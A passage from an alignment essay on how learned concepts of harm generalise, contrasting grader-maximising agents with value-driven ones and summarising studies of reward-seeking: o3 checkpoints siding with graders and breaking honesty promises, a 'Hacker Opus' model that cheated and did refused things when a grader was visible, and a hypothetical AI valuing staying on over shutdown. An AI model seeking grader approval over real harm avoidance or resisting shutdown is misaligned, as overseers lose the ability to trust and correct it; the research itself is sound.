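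A better learner can fix the problem without new labels. Among 1,000 correct labels, about 25 contradict $c = 0$. A learner that settles for a simple rule with 97.5% accuracy will ignore them, but one that looks for a pattern in its mistakes will find that all 25 lie in one corner, where the old solvent is just under ten units, and will work out that the new solvent counts too.

A better model may still not get $c$ exactly right, because only two or three labels in 1,000 are inconsistent with $c = 0.9$. This error hardly matters while the factory can buy just one unit of new solvent, since the best plan permitted under $c = 0.9$ puts 10.1 units into the river. If the factory can later buy 20 units, a planner with $c = 0.9$ uses about 11.1 units of new solvent and no old solvent, which is 11% over the limit. A planner with $c = 0$ would put 30 units into the river. Better learning removes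 most of the excess, but the remaining error grows with distance from the labels, and whether an 11% excess is tolerable depends on the river.

The labels could also have been less informative. If nobody had used the new solvent, $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ would fit equally well, and even careful analysis of the data could not decide between them. A few labels from outside the usual range could still help, such as one for a plan with 5 units of old solvent and 8 of new. Background knowledge could help too. A learner that knows what solvents are, and that fish react to everything in the water, would guess that the two amounts add up. Much of the optimism is based on the fact that current language models have a great deal of such knowledge before they see any labels about harm.

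### From patches to the prohibition behind them

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a system could learn from people's corrections after a nearest unblocked strategy appears. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its makers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggested treating each correction as an example instead of a complete instruction, so that the robot infers what the corrections have in common and stops breaking vases. Even the first correction requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

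He hoped that a system given enough patches of enough different kinds might infer unstated prohibitions that look nothing like the patches, such as one against imprisoning small children. He left open whether that is possible, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people who issue the patches.

Children can generalise correctly about harm in easy cases. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break blue ones. A learner that prefers simple rules would also get this right, because "do not break vases" is simpler than a rule that mentions colour. But the preference helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits everything it has seen.

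The solvent example is a hard case because the wrong rule mentions one quantity and the true rule mentions two. Suppose people correct the planner several times, and every plan they reject uses 9 to 10 units of old solvent and one unit of new. The planner could infer that both solvents count, or it could infer that the limit of ten was slightly too high and move to $a \le 9$. This second rule is wrong about as many labelled plans as the old one, but its errors on them all forbid harmless plans. It leads the planner to $a = 9$, $b = 1$, which is the best harmless plan, so the planner would now pass every test. When the supply of new solvent grows to 20 units, the same rule permits a plan that puts 29 units into the river. Good behaviour after a few corrections is therefore weak evidence that the planner has learned the true rule.

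### Reasons in place of lists

If the problem is that several rules fit the same examples, an obvious remedy is to tell the learner the reason for the examples. A learner told only to "use at most ten units of the old solvent" has no limit for the new one. If it is told instead that "fish die when there are more than ten units of solvent in the water", it knows that the limit applies to the new solvent too, even if it has never seen a labeled example with more than one unit of it.

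Two leading developers now make a bet of this sort. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that it used to give its Claude models a list of standalone principles, but now thinks models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways to act well in new situations. The new constitution concerns the main model's behaviour and is separate from the rules behind Constitutional Classifiers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that they generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules, and that they try to explain the rules they keep.

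Askell and colleagues argue partly that a model learns more from a rule than the rule itself. Suppose Claude were taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where that does not serve the person. It might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and that trait could generalise badly to situations the rule was never about. They present this as their current understanding of how training works, and it could turn out differently for other models or training methods.

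They still keep a small set of rules about things Claude should never do. They think clear rules make most sense where errors would be so serious that people need to predict and check what the model does, or where its judgement may not be robust enough. They also ask Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical conclusions for now, because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone noticing. Teaching the model reasons is supposed to prevent this, and oversight is a hedge in case it doesn't.

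OpenAI made a similar move on October 29, 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, one of which is to minimise harm. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions have to use judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a new provision that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. A single provision like this, about the purpose of a prohibition, covers many cases that would otherwise need separate patches, including the plan by Arbital's happiness machine to pay humans to administer the heroin.

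The new Spec also has an example of a harm that no instruction mentions. A user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order confirmation visible to the model refers to a severe peanut allergy. The model should raise the allergy before ordering. thezvi accepts the general point but finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally comes with peanuts and people with that allergy seldom order it. The wider complaint is that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples teach a model little about what to do when considerations conflict. Labels that cluster on clear cases have the same weakness, and an explanation narrows down the possible rules only if it decides cases that the examples left open.

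Writing the reason down also does not guarantee that the model will act on it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match their document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI is exploring training methods that would help models internalise it.

### Faces and face detectors

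Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that when training goes well, the gap between a learned concept and the human one may be small. She was answering Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin everything. In his example, a machine that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent moment.

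Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet programs that learn from photographs do not leave out noses. She looked at a website that generates pictures of people who do not exist and found almost none with obvious deformities, although she once saw somebody whose face was neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, much as a person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom. Systems that learn from large amounts of data make different and usually smaller mistakes, which shrink as the data grow. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

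She also doubts that small differences in values would be disastrous, and under one condition she is certainly right. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat V(x)$ the learned estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x^*$ is truly the best option and $\hat x$ is the one that looks best to the system, then

$$V(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat x) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat V(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

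If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every option, the system loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it searches. But training on examples typically makes the error small only on average, so the estimate can still be very wrong for a few options, like the train crash in the two-switch railway. A more realistic example is a system tampering with its own sensors so that everything looks fine. An estimate that is accurate in every normal situation could still give that option the highest score.

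A similar reply applies to the example of faces. A face generator turns random numbers into pictures that resemble the photographs it learned from, so it produces typical faces. A face detector scores any picture for how much it looks like a face. To find the picture with the highest score, a program can start from an arbitrary image and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the score. The result usually does not look like a person. The generator's success is little evidence that this search will find a face, because the generator stays close to familiar pictures, while the search moves toward pictures that the detector mistakenly scores very highly.

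Defenders of the analogy point out that nobody makes faces that way. One can also ask a generator for its most probable face, which looks ordinary. So "the most face-like image" has two meanings, and only one leads to anything strange.

A planner with a learned harm concept looks for the highest value of some other quantity among the plans that pass, so it does not quite fit either description. It puts no direct pressure on the harm score, because it is not looking for the plan that seems most harmless. But it does not draw typical plans from human examples either, and as the rivers showed, its search is enough to select plans that pass only because the concept misjudges them. A generator's safety comes from copying what people have already done, so it is less useful for a task that nobody has yet done well. Whether a competent agent would search in a way that exploits its own concept is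 a separate dispute.

### Cats, honesty and the cases that come up

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes the most developed case for tolerating an imperfect concept. Carlsmith is also a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, so the two documents are not independent sources. He argues against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that AIs trained by current methods will have strange, inhuman drives and that these will be fatal once the AIs are powerful enough.

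Carlsmith compares a system that identifies which pictures in a set contain cats, then chooses one, with a system that does the same for options compatible with a common-sense reading of its instructions. Image classifiers work in a partly inhuman way and can be fooled by certain doctored pictures that would not fool a person, but they are reliable enough on many new pictures, including pictures unlike their training data. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle why the second task should be much harder, provided that the training labels are accurate and the system is not deliberately misleading its trainers. He adds that he is not an expert on the evidence about classifiers, and that AIs which might destroy the world should meet a far higher standard.

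This directly challenges the reasoning in Yudkowsky's essay on smiles. An astronomical number of concepts fit any set of labels, including labels for cats, yet classifiers mostly learn something close to the right concept of a cat. The number of possible concepts therefore cannot show on its own that learning will fail. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy.

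He extends the point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in certain other cases. An AI that cares about schmonesty instead of honesty is still safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People's concepts of honesty differ in the same way. Bob and Sally may disagree about what honesty requires in some far-fetched scenario and still both be honest in every situation that arises.

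The comparison is weakest at the words "chooses one". As the solvent example showed, a rule that rarely fails when a system picks a permitted plan at random can fail every time it picks the highest-scoring one. Likewise, far-fetched cases that are schmonest but not honest matter little if they turn up only by chance, but an agent whose objective rewards dishonesty has a reason to look for them.

Carlsmith recognises much of this. He distinguishes between classifying an unfamiliar cat correctly and creating the most cat-like image possible, and thinks the first needs a less exact concept because nothing is optimising for it directly. He hopes that a concept like honesty will work in the first way, as a test that actions must pass. He concedes that nearest unblocked strategies remain a problem for an AI that pursues long-term results under such a test, and that an inhuman concept makes it harder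 for people to predict where the test will fail. But he denies that anybody has shown the test to be fragile, meaning that slightly different criteria with the same effects during training would probably lead to catastrophe.

He suggests settling some of this by training a system on one range of options and seeing how its choices carry over to another. Christiano had likewise told Yudkowsky that it is an empirical question which parts of the problem are hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late. A simple system could seem to have learned the concept perfectly because its test problems resembled its training problems, and the important differences might appear only once much more capable systems were in use.

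### Knowing what people mean by harm

Better models will presumably describe human ideas of harm more accurately, but the argument about edges concerns the rule a model uses to choose plans. A model can describe accurately what people mean by harm and still choose its plans by some other rule, much like Bostrom's smile-making machine.

Faulty labels can separate what a model can explain about harm from the rule it learns to apply. Suppose the inspectors who labelled the solvent plans tested the water with a strip that reacts only to the old solvent. They would have marked every plan with $a \le 10$ as harmless, and the 25 labels in every thousand that conflict with that rule would disappear. A careless learner might still arrive at some other rule, but an excellent one will reproduce the inspectors' mistake exactly. It may also be able to explain, if asked, that the new solvent is just as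 bad for the fish. But training rewarded it for predicting the labels, and the chemistry doesn't help with that. More capability and more labels of the same kind therefore entrench the wrong rule. The remedy is a better test strip, or some way of eliciting the model's knowledge of the chemistry.

In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes the gap as one between capability and disposition. He expects that sufficiently advanced AIs will be able to extend human concepts to new cases as people would on reflection, but he thinks the main difficulty is getting them to do so when they act. He has some grounds for hope, because language models learn what "harmless" and "honest" mean from human writing before anyone trains them to behave well, so these concepts are available when the later training shapes their motives. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept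 of genetic fitness to which evolution could attach their desires. Having a concept early makes it more likely to guide behaviour, but falls well short of guaranteeing that it will.

### Cases that people dispute

So far the learner has had a right answer to find, because the river either suffers or does not. Many questions about harm are less clear. Annotators often disagreed on the borderline prompts in *Paved with True Intents*, and when they disagree, a model cannot match all of them however well it learns. Carlsmith gives the example of medical experiments on pigs, where existing moral practice may not determine a single correct answer and people can extend the same values in different ways.

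Disagreement about what counts as harm limits how exact a concept of harm can be, and also how exact it needs to be. Grace points out that human values cover a region rather than a single point, since people would probably still differ after long reflection. A future decided by an AI with values in that region would be no worse, on average, than one decided by some other person. Carlsmith adds that more doubtful cases often matter less. For example, someone who values life and is unsure whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive can reasonably care less about the answer than about the life of an animal. Recognising the gravest harms, such as killing everyone, does not require subtle philosophy.

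Manipulation is his main exception. People care a great deal about not being manipulated, but they haven't settled where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. An AI that can predict how a person will respond to each possible sentence will face this question constantly, in forms that no teacher or advertiser has met. It can't always ask the person, because the situation may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or, as sometimes happens, the wording of the question would determine whether the person says yes or no.

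A search can also exploit such a case. The messages that best win votes or sell subscriptions may well be the ones closest to manipulation, so a search for them will favour options on which people disagree and the labels are least reliable. Carlsmith would prefer to leave the subtlest questions until safe AIs can help people answer them. But he worries that questions about manipulation cannot wait, because the AIs giving that help will already be in a position to manipulate the people who rely on them.

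## The case that an agent need not search against its own harm concept

The planner in the solvent example searches for plans that clean more, and it treats its harm concept only as a test those plans must pass. It has no concern of its own for the river, so it has no reason to reject a plan that passes only because the concept is wrong. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that agents need not be designed this way. An agent built to satisfy a separate judge has a reason to look for the judge's mistakes, while an agent that itself cares about avoiding harm has a reason to avoid plans that would fool its own judgement.

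### A diamond maker and its grader

Turner's example is an AI meant to make diamonds. One way to build it is to combine an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Turner allows the grader to be extremely good, imagining people with enhanced abilities who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would yield over the next century.

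Turner thinks even this grader would fail. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and one of them will impair the people studying it, so that they stop early and give it an enormous grade. An actor that wants the highest grade will choose that plan, even if it makes no diamonds. One critic proposed spending the first 4,999 years on careful upgrades to the graders and their AI helpers, and then refusing to grade any plan that still seemed unsafe to examine. Turner replied that the actor would win anyway unless the whole procedure made no errors on any possible plan.

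Turner's grader can be a part of the agent's own mind that rates imagined plans, so the actor does not have to tamper with anything in the outside world, unlike the agent in Yudkowsky's objection, which seized the judge. He thinks open-ended tasks are the hardest to grade because more can happen in them. It would be hard to construct a video game position that made a person blurt out a ridiculously high score, but a real-world plan could exploit that person's particular fears and desires.

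An AI could instead value diamonds themselves. Turner compares such an AI to a child whose mother has taught him to care about working hard and behaving well. This child gains nothing from a plan that merely looks like work, but he would gain by deceiving his mother if he cared only about her opinion of him.

Turner thinks grading plans becomes dangerous when the grade is the main or only thing an agent is trying to increase. He sees no danger in thinking of five ways to spend the day with his brother, grading them by how fun they sound, and picking the best. But someone whose sole purpose in life was to carry out the plan they would rate as most fun would have a reason to seek out whatever distorted their ratings.

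### Why an imperfect value may be good enough

A grader facing an exhaustive search has to be right about every plan, since one large mistake can decide the outcome. Turner thinks that an agent's own values do not have to meet this standard, because a value is a set of influences on decisions, each of which becomes active in certain situations. One such influence might be "if this plan could easily include more diamonds, change it so that it does". If the agent lost that influence, it would stop improving its plans in that way, but its other influences would still favour diamonds.

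He also imagines a faulty influence that takes complete control whenever he sees a certain QR code and otherwise does nothing. This error in his values could hardly be larger, but his life would probably go much the same. People likewise love their mothers for decades without an exactly correct or unchanging value guiding how they do it.

This reasoning depends on the agent rarely meeting the inputs on which its values go wrong. Turner gives two reasons to expect that. First, realistic agents consider few plans. He says that he usually considers at most three in a planning session and relies mostly on learned habits and his sense of what to think about next. Second, a thoughtful agent can evaluate its own methods of planning. It can foresee that if it generated every plan and carried out the one it rated highest, it would probably choose a plan whose rating was due to an error in its evaluation.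 An agent that wants diamonds will therefore reject that method.

A solvent planner of this kind would care about the fish. If offered a plan with 20 units of new solvent, it might notice that it had never seen the effect of more than one unit and ask for a test first. The original planner has no such reason to stop, because the plan satisfies its rule.

### Selection among a few plans

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner had described a real danger but had not shown that his alternative avoids it. If an AI considers only two or three plans and they are good enough to be useful, some process has strongly selected them, and that process could have selected for slightly the wrong thing. A factory that asks an experienced engineer for three cleaning plans will get three that already save money. If years of practice have taught the engineer to save money by using the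 new solvent, all three may harm the river.

Shah also asked how the AI would come to value diamonds in the first place. During training, people might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds in training but could later lead the AI to fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner's child could similarly learn to value hard work for its own sake and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades fell. Losing one influence out of many may be harmless, as Turner says, but these agents have acquired a different value and will pursue it competently.

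Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, argued that a programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them, while the AI values diamonds as the AI understands them. Where the two concepts differ, what the programmer sees as exploiting an edge case will look to the AI like a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes considered this the same conflict as the one between an actor and a grader, with the programmer moved off-stage. In the solvent example, the planner's concern protects the river only if the planner understands what harms the river. If the planner takes "harming the river" to mean "using more than ten units of old solvent", it will not see a large dose of new solvent as a trick.

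The two positions come closest in Shah's example of impure diamonds. An AI that values diamonds runs a huge number of factories and thinks of a process that would save energy but leave some impurities in the stones. At that scale even a 0.001% improvement is worth a great deal, so the AI has to work out how impure a diamond can be before it is no longer a diamond. Its search for efficiency has led it to the edge of its own concept, although it never set out to deceive itself. Turner answered that an agent with values may stumble on such errors but wants to avoid them, while an agent that maximizes a grade seeks them out. The difference is real when the agent can recognise the error, because the agent then has a reason to ask people about the impurities, but it gives no protection when the agent is confidently wrong.

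Shah also thought that Turner was asking too much of graders. A grader can have flaws and still be safe if the agent using it cannot find or exploit them. And an agent whose only standard is the grade would not be defeating its own purposes by fooling the grader, because the result would not be a mistake by that standard. Turner agreed that the conflict he had in mind was within the combined system of people and AI. Shah answered that the combined system has the same conflict when the AI has values of its own, since people must keep working to make those values accurate while the AI looks for options that score highly by them.

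Human beings are an awkward example for both sides. They have values of their own and consider few plans, yet, as another commenter pointed out, they regularly fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and might run into as many bad ideas. Turner replied that most of the human cases involve other people deliberately trying to deceive them. The commenter thought many harmful ideologies began with someone honestly trying to answer a hard question, and Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had supposed.

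### Whether advanced agents will maximize at all

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement years earlier, in the comments on Arbital's article about nearest unblocked strategies. Christiano held that when people want something they cannot define explicitly, they have to build a system that does not maximize anything explicitly defined. Yudkowsky thought that advanced agents would maximize something, and he expected Christiano to offer approval-directed agents as the counterexample. Like the burrito maker, these agents do what an overseer would approve of.

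Yudkowsky bet that such agents would turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out their design in more detail. An agent could, for instance, predict how much the overseer would approve of each available action and take the one with the highest prediction, which would mean it was maximizing predicted approval. This is harmless enough when the agent has three ordinary actions to choose from, but with billions of possible messages or programs, it resembles the actor in Turner's first design. The exchange ended without an answer from Christiano.

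Commercial pressure may push developers towards maximizers. One of Turner's critics argued that an AI that did its best to maximize would beat one that did not, if they started with equal resources. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every possible plan has to spend effort defending itself against the deceptive ones. Another commenter added that exact maximization is useless for long-term planning, since estimates of the distant future are so noisy that the top-scoring plan mostly reflects noise. That commenter expected real systems to use something like a softmax rule, which chooses plan $i$ with probability

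$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{V_j/T}},$$

where $V_i$ is the plan's estimated value and $T$ sets how much randomness the rule allows.

This kind of randomness helps when the scores are close. But at $T = 1$, a plan that scores 10 points more than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The critic who had raised competition gave the example of an AI that has a flawed goal and estimates a vastly higher value for staying on than for obeying an order to shut down. Softmax would then give almost the same result as taking the maximum. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, limits the effect of such a score in a way that softmax does not.

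### Testing what a model learned from its grader

In his exchange with Shah, Turner said that he opposed building agents that maximize a grade and that he thought developers would not get them. Researchers have begun to test this prediction about training. Much of the training of current models is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This could produce a model that pursues what the grader was supposed to measure, or one that pursues the grader's score. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

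*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour follows those beliefs. Suppose two planners both keep the total solvent released into a river under ten units while an inspector tests the water. Both then come to believe that the test doesn't measure a new solvent. A planner that cares about the river will keep to its old plan, but one that cares about passing inspection will start adding the new solvent.

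The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, further trained a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented its grader's preferences as established fact. They did not just tell the model about these preferences because it might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. The documents left out how any AI responded to the preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

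Early attempts failed because models passed a preference from one authority to another. A model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The team therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers some feature and that another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. A second copy reads the reverse. Let $p_1$ be the share of attempts in which the first copy produces the feature, and $p_2$ the share for the second copy. The measure is the difference between their log-odds:

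$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Most of the features were matters of programming taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As a check, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

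The main experiment used checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other.

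In a test of honesty, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in training broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the scale above. The belief about the grader therefore roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later on.

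The late copy had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. The early copy became more honest under both sets of documents, probably because both sets kept mentioning promises.

This is evidence against Turner's prediction, but it has limits. The experiments cover coding tasks and a model without safety training, so they do not show how a released model treats a question about harm. The implanted beliefs did not always surface when they were relevant, and the researchers cannot rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents about different authorities. The test also measures whose preferences a model follows, not whether it searches for plans that would deceive the grader, as Turner's diamond maker does. Højmark and colleagues also note,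 citing Turner, that a model can earn high rewards without having any concept of reward, and they do not count such a model as reward-seeking.

The results raise the possibility that an agent whose harm concept came from a grader has learned to predict what the grader will mark as harmful. Adding more labels, the remedy for the solvent rule, may not correct this, because the agent's predictions will also match the new labels and training won't penalise them. If the grader is wrong about some of the new cases, training favours a model that follows the grader over one that responds to harm itself. In the same study, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

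### Models that behave differently when graded

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, and the difference could come from the model, the amount of reinforcement learning or the details of the replication. Still, it is evidence against the idea that any such training turns a model into a reward-seeker.

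An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that a model can have both dispositions at once. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating, and nicknamed it "Hacker Opus". It cheated readily on graded tasks. But it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and it generally did no worse than the normal model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. However, the researchers could get it to do the things it had otherwise refused to do if they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

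An aversion to harm that is active in some situations and inactive in others is the kind of influence that Turner calls a value. His QR code was reassuring because he would almost never see it. Signs of a grader are much more common, and an AI agent working in a company will often encounter tests, scores and automatic checks. If those switch off its aversion to harm, the agent could have learned an accurate concept of harm and still ignore it in much of its work.

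Astral Codex Ten reports that the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist is more optimistic. In everyday use of models known for cheating on benchmarks, Nostalgebraist has seen overconfidence and an irritating prose style but no elaborate deception. Nostalgebraist suspects that quick habits carry over from graded tasks to ordinary ones, while long, goal-directed schemes do not. This is one user's impression, though it agrees with what Qi and colleagues found when there was no sign of a grader.

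### Which traits training makes more common

Whether future models will resemble Turner's value-driven agent depends on which traits training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly discussed these pressures in qualitative terms. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. They hope it will help developers identify and address the causes of misaligned traits. For a harm concept trained by a grader, such measurements could in principle show whether training was strengthening concern about harm or attention to the grader.

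*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same subject with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, which ignores changes to the trait from other causes, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average level of a trait, $w$ is reproductive success and $\bar w$ is its average. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to accompany behaviour that does. The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on the quality of the action and ignored the trait, but the trait became more common when it was correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. Further experiments tested the equation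 on small language models.

A simple calculation shows how a small, persistent grading error could affect a learned harm concept. Suppose 1% of solvent planners care about passing inspection, the rest care about the river, and planners multiply in proportion to their reward. If the inspector is always right, both kinds earn the same and the 1% stays at 1%. If the inspector is wrong in one case out of twenty, and only the planners that care about passing inspection earn the reward in those cases, their ratio to the rest grows by a factor of $1/0.95$ each round. After 100 rounds they make up about 63% of the population. Real training adjusts a single network and does not breed separate planners, so the figures illustrate only how such an error can add up.

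Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may also favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances. If 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind can earn a reward at most 100 times, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn one every time. With 100 kinds of task, the trick's maximum falls to ten. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant by the end of training, even if they are very rare at the start.

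Concern about harm also applies widely, and a language model has the concept before reinforcement learning begins, which was Carlsmith's reason for hope. But training rewards that concern only where harm is possible and the grader detects it. Many programming exercises offer no opportunity for harm, though all of them reward attention to the grader. Developers who want the kind of agent Turner describes would therefore need many varied tasks in which avoiding harm affects the score, and a grader that rarely makes mistakes about harm that the model can predict.

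## The case for keeping the agent away from the edge

The answers so far work only if training goes well, so that the learner finds something close to the true rule or the agent cares about harm for its own sake. Supporters of a more pessimistic answer accept most of the argument about edges and expect the learned concept to still miss some harms after training. They think designers can reduce the danger a good deal by narrowing what the system may do or making its search less thorough, so that it is less likely to land on those harms.

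### Conservative concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the first approach with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and $9^{999}$, which are very unlike the examples. "All odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and includes only nine numbers. "All primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and includes seven. A list of the four examples includes the fewest, but it isn't simple and includes nothing new. A conservative learner would choose one of the two rules limited to 3 through 19, because they are simple but include little beyond the examples.

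The solvent rule resembles "all odd numbers". Suppose the factory can buy up to 20 units of each solvent. The rule $a \le 10$ then permits half of all possible plans, and 95% of those use more of the new solvent than any labelled plan did.

The article's main example is the burrito problem: getting an AI to make an actual burrito that is safe to eat. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things, it has no reason to exclude poison until somebody shows it a poisoned burrito. It may then learn to avoid botulinum toxin but not ricin, then ricin but not radioactive iodine. A conservative learner starts from burritos that happen to contain no poison and rejects anything too unlike them, so people do not have to think of every poison. (Christiano, as described earlier, thought that a good judge would make this extra caution unnecessary.) The rule also has to apply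 to the burrito itself rather than its camera image, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

One reader asked whether this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid wrong approvals. The reply was that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the system may lack the information to tell what people meant. For example, a solvent learner that treated a missed harm as a hundred times as bad as a false alarm might still only tighten its rule to about $a \le 9$, which does not limit the new solvent, as described earlier.

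*Open-Category Classification* proposes a penalty aimed at this gap. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs in two, and both parts extend far beyond the data. The proposed penalty applies to the volume that the classifier assigns to known categories, so that "unknown" becomes the default answer. The usual penalty on complexity stops the learner from memorising its examples. The post reports no experiments and notes that measuring the volume directly would be impractical for inputs such as colour images.

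### Learning from approved examples only

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI at the time, tried to make this kind of caution precise without using any forbidden examples. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a machine that can place individual atoms studies approved burritos and learns a probability distribution over them, $b$. It cannot make everything that $b$ describes, so it draws its own burritos from another distribution, $f$. The danger is that $f$ may make something likely that was almost impossible under $b$. Taylor measures this in "bits of unnaturalness":

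$$k = \log_2 \max_x \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}.$$

If no burrito is more than eight times as likely under $f$ as under $b$, then $k$ is at most 3. Let $c(x) \ge 0$ be the harm that burrito $x$ does. Whatever $c$ is,

$$\mathbb{E}_f[c] \le 2^k\, \mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

The machine therefore does at most eight times the expected harm of ordinary burrito-making, even though nobody has told it what harm is.

Taylor also described several weaknesses. Any new way of making burritos produces burritos that were unlikely under the old ways, so a strict limit on $k$ could paralyse the machine. A low $k$ for one burrito does not guarantee a low $k$ for a long series. And if ordinary actions have large remote effects, good and bad, that cancel out on average, a single bit is enough for a system to keep only the bad half.

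Armstrong raised a different objection. Suppose a distant gamma-ray burst added radioactive carbon to the food supply, so every approved burrito was slightly radioactive. By the time the machine starts work, the radiation has faded and ordinary burritos no longer match the examples. Suppose also that some of the examples contained bits of tin foil, so the machine has learned that burritos may contain metal. It could then fill a burrito with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon atoms until the proportion of radioactive carbon matches the examples. By Taylor's measure, this burrito would be more natural than an ordinary one.

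A commenter objected that a burrito full of tiny machines would be very unnatural too. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that the examples ruled out every normal burrito and not this one. He admitted the story was contrived. His general point was that examples can share an accidental feature, which a powerful search may be able to reproduce by strange means when ordinary means can't.

### Asking about unusual steps

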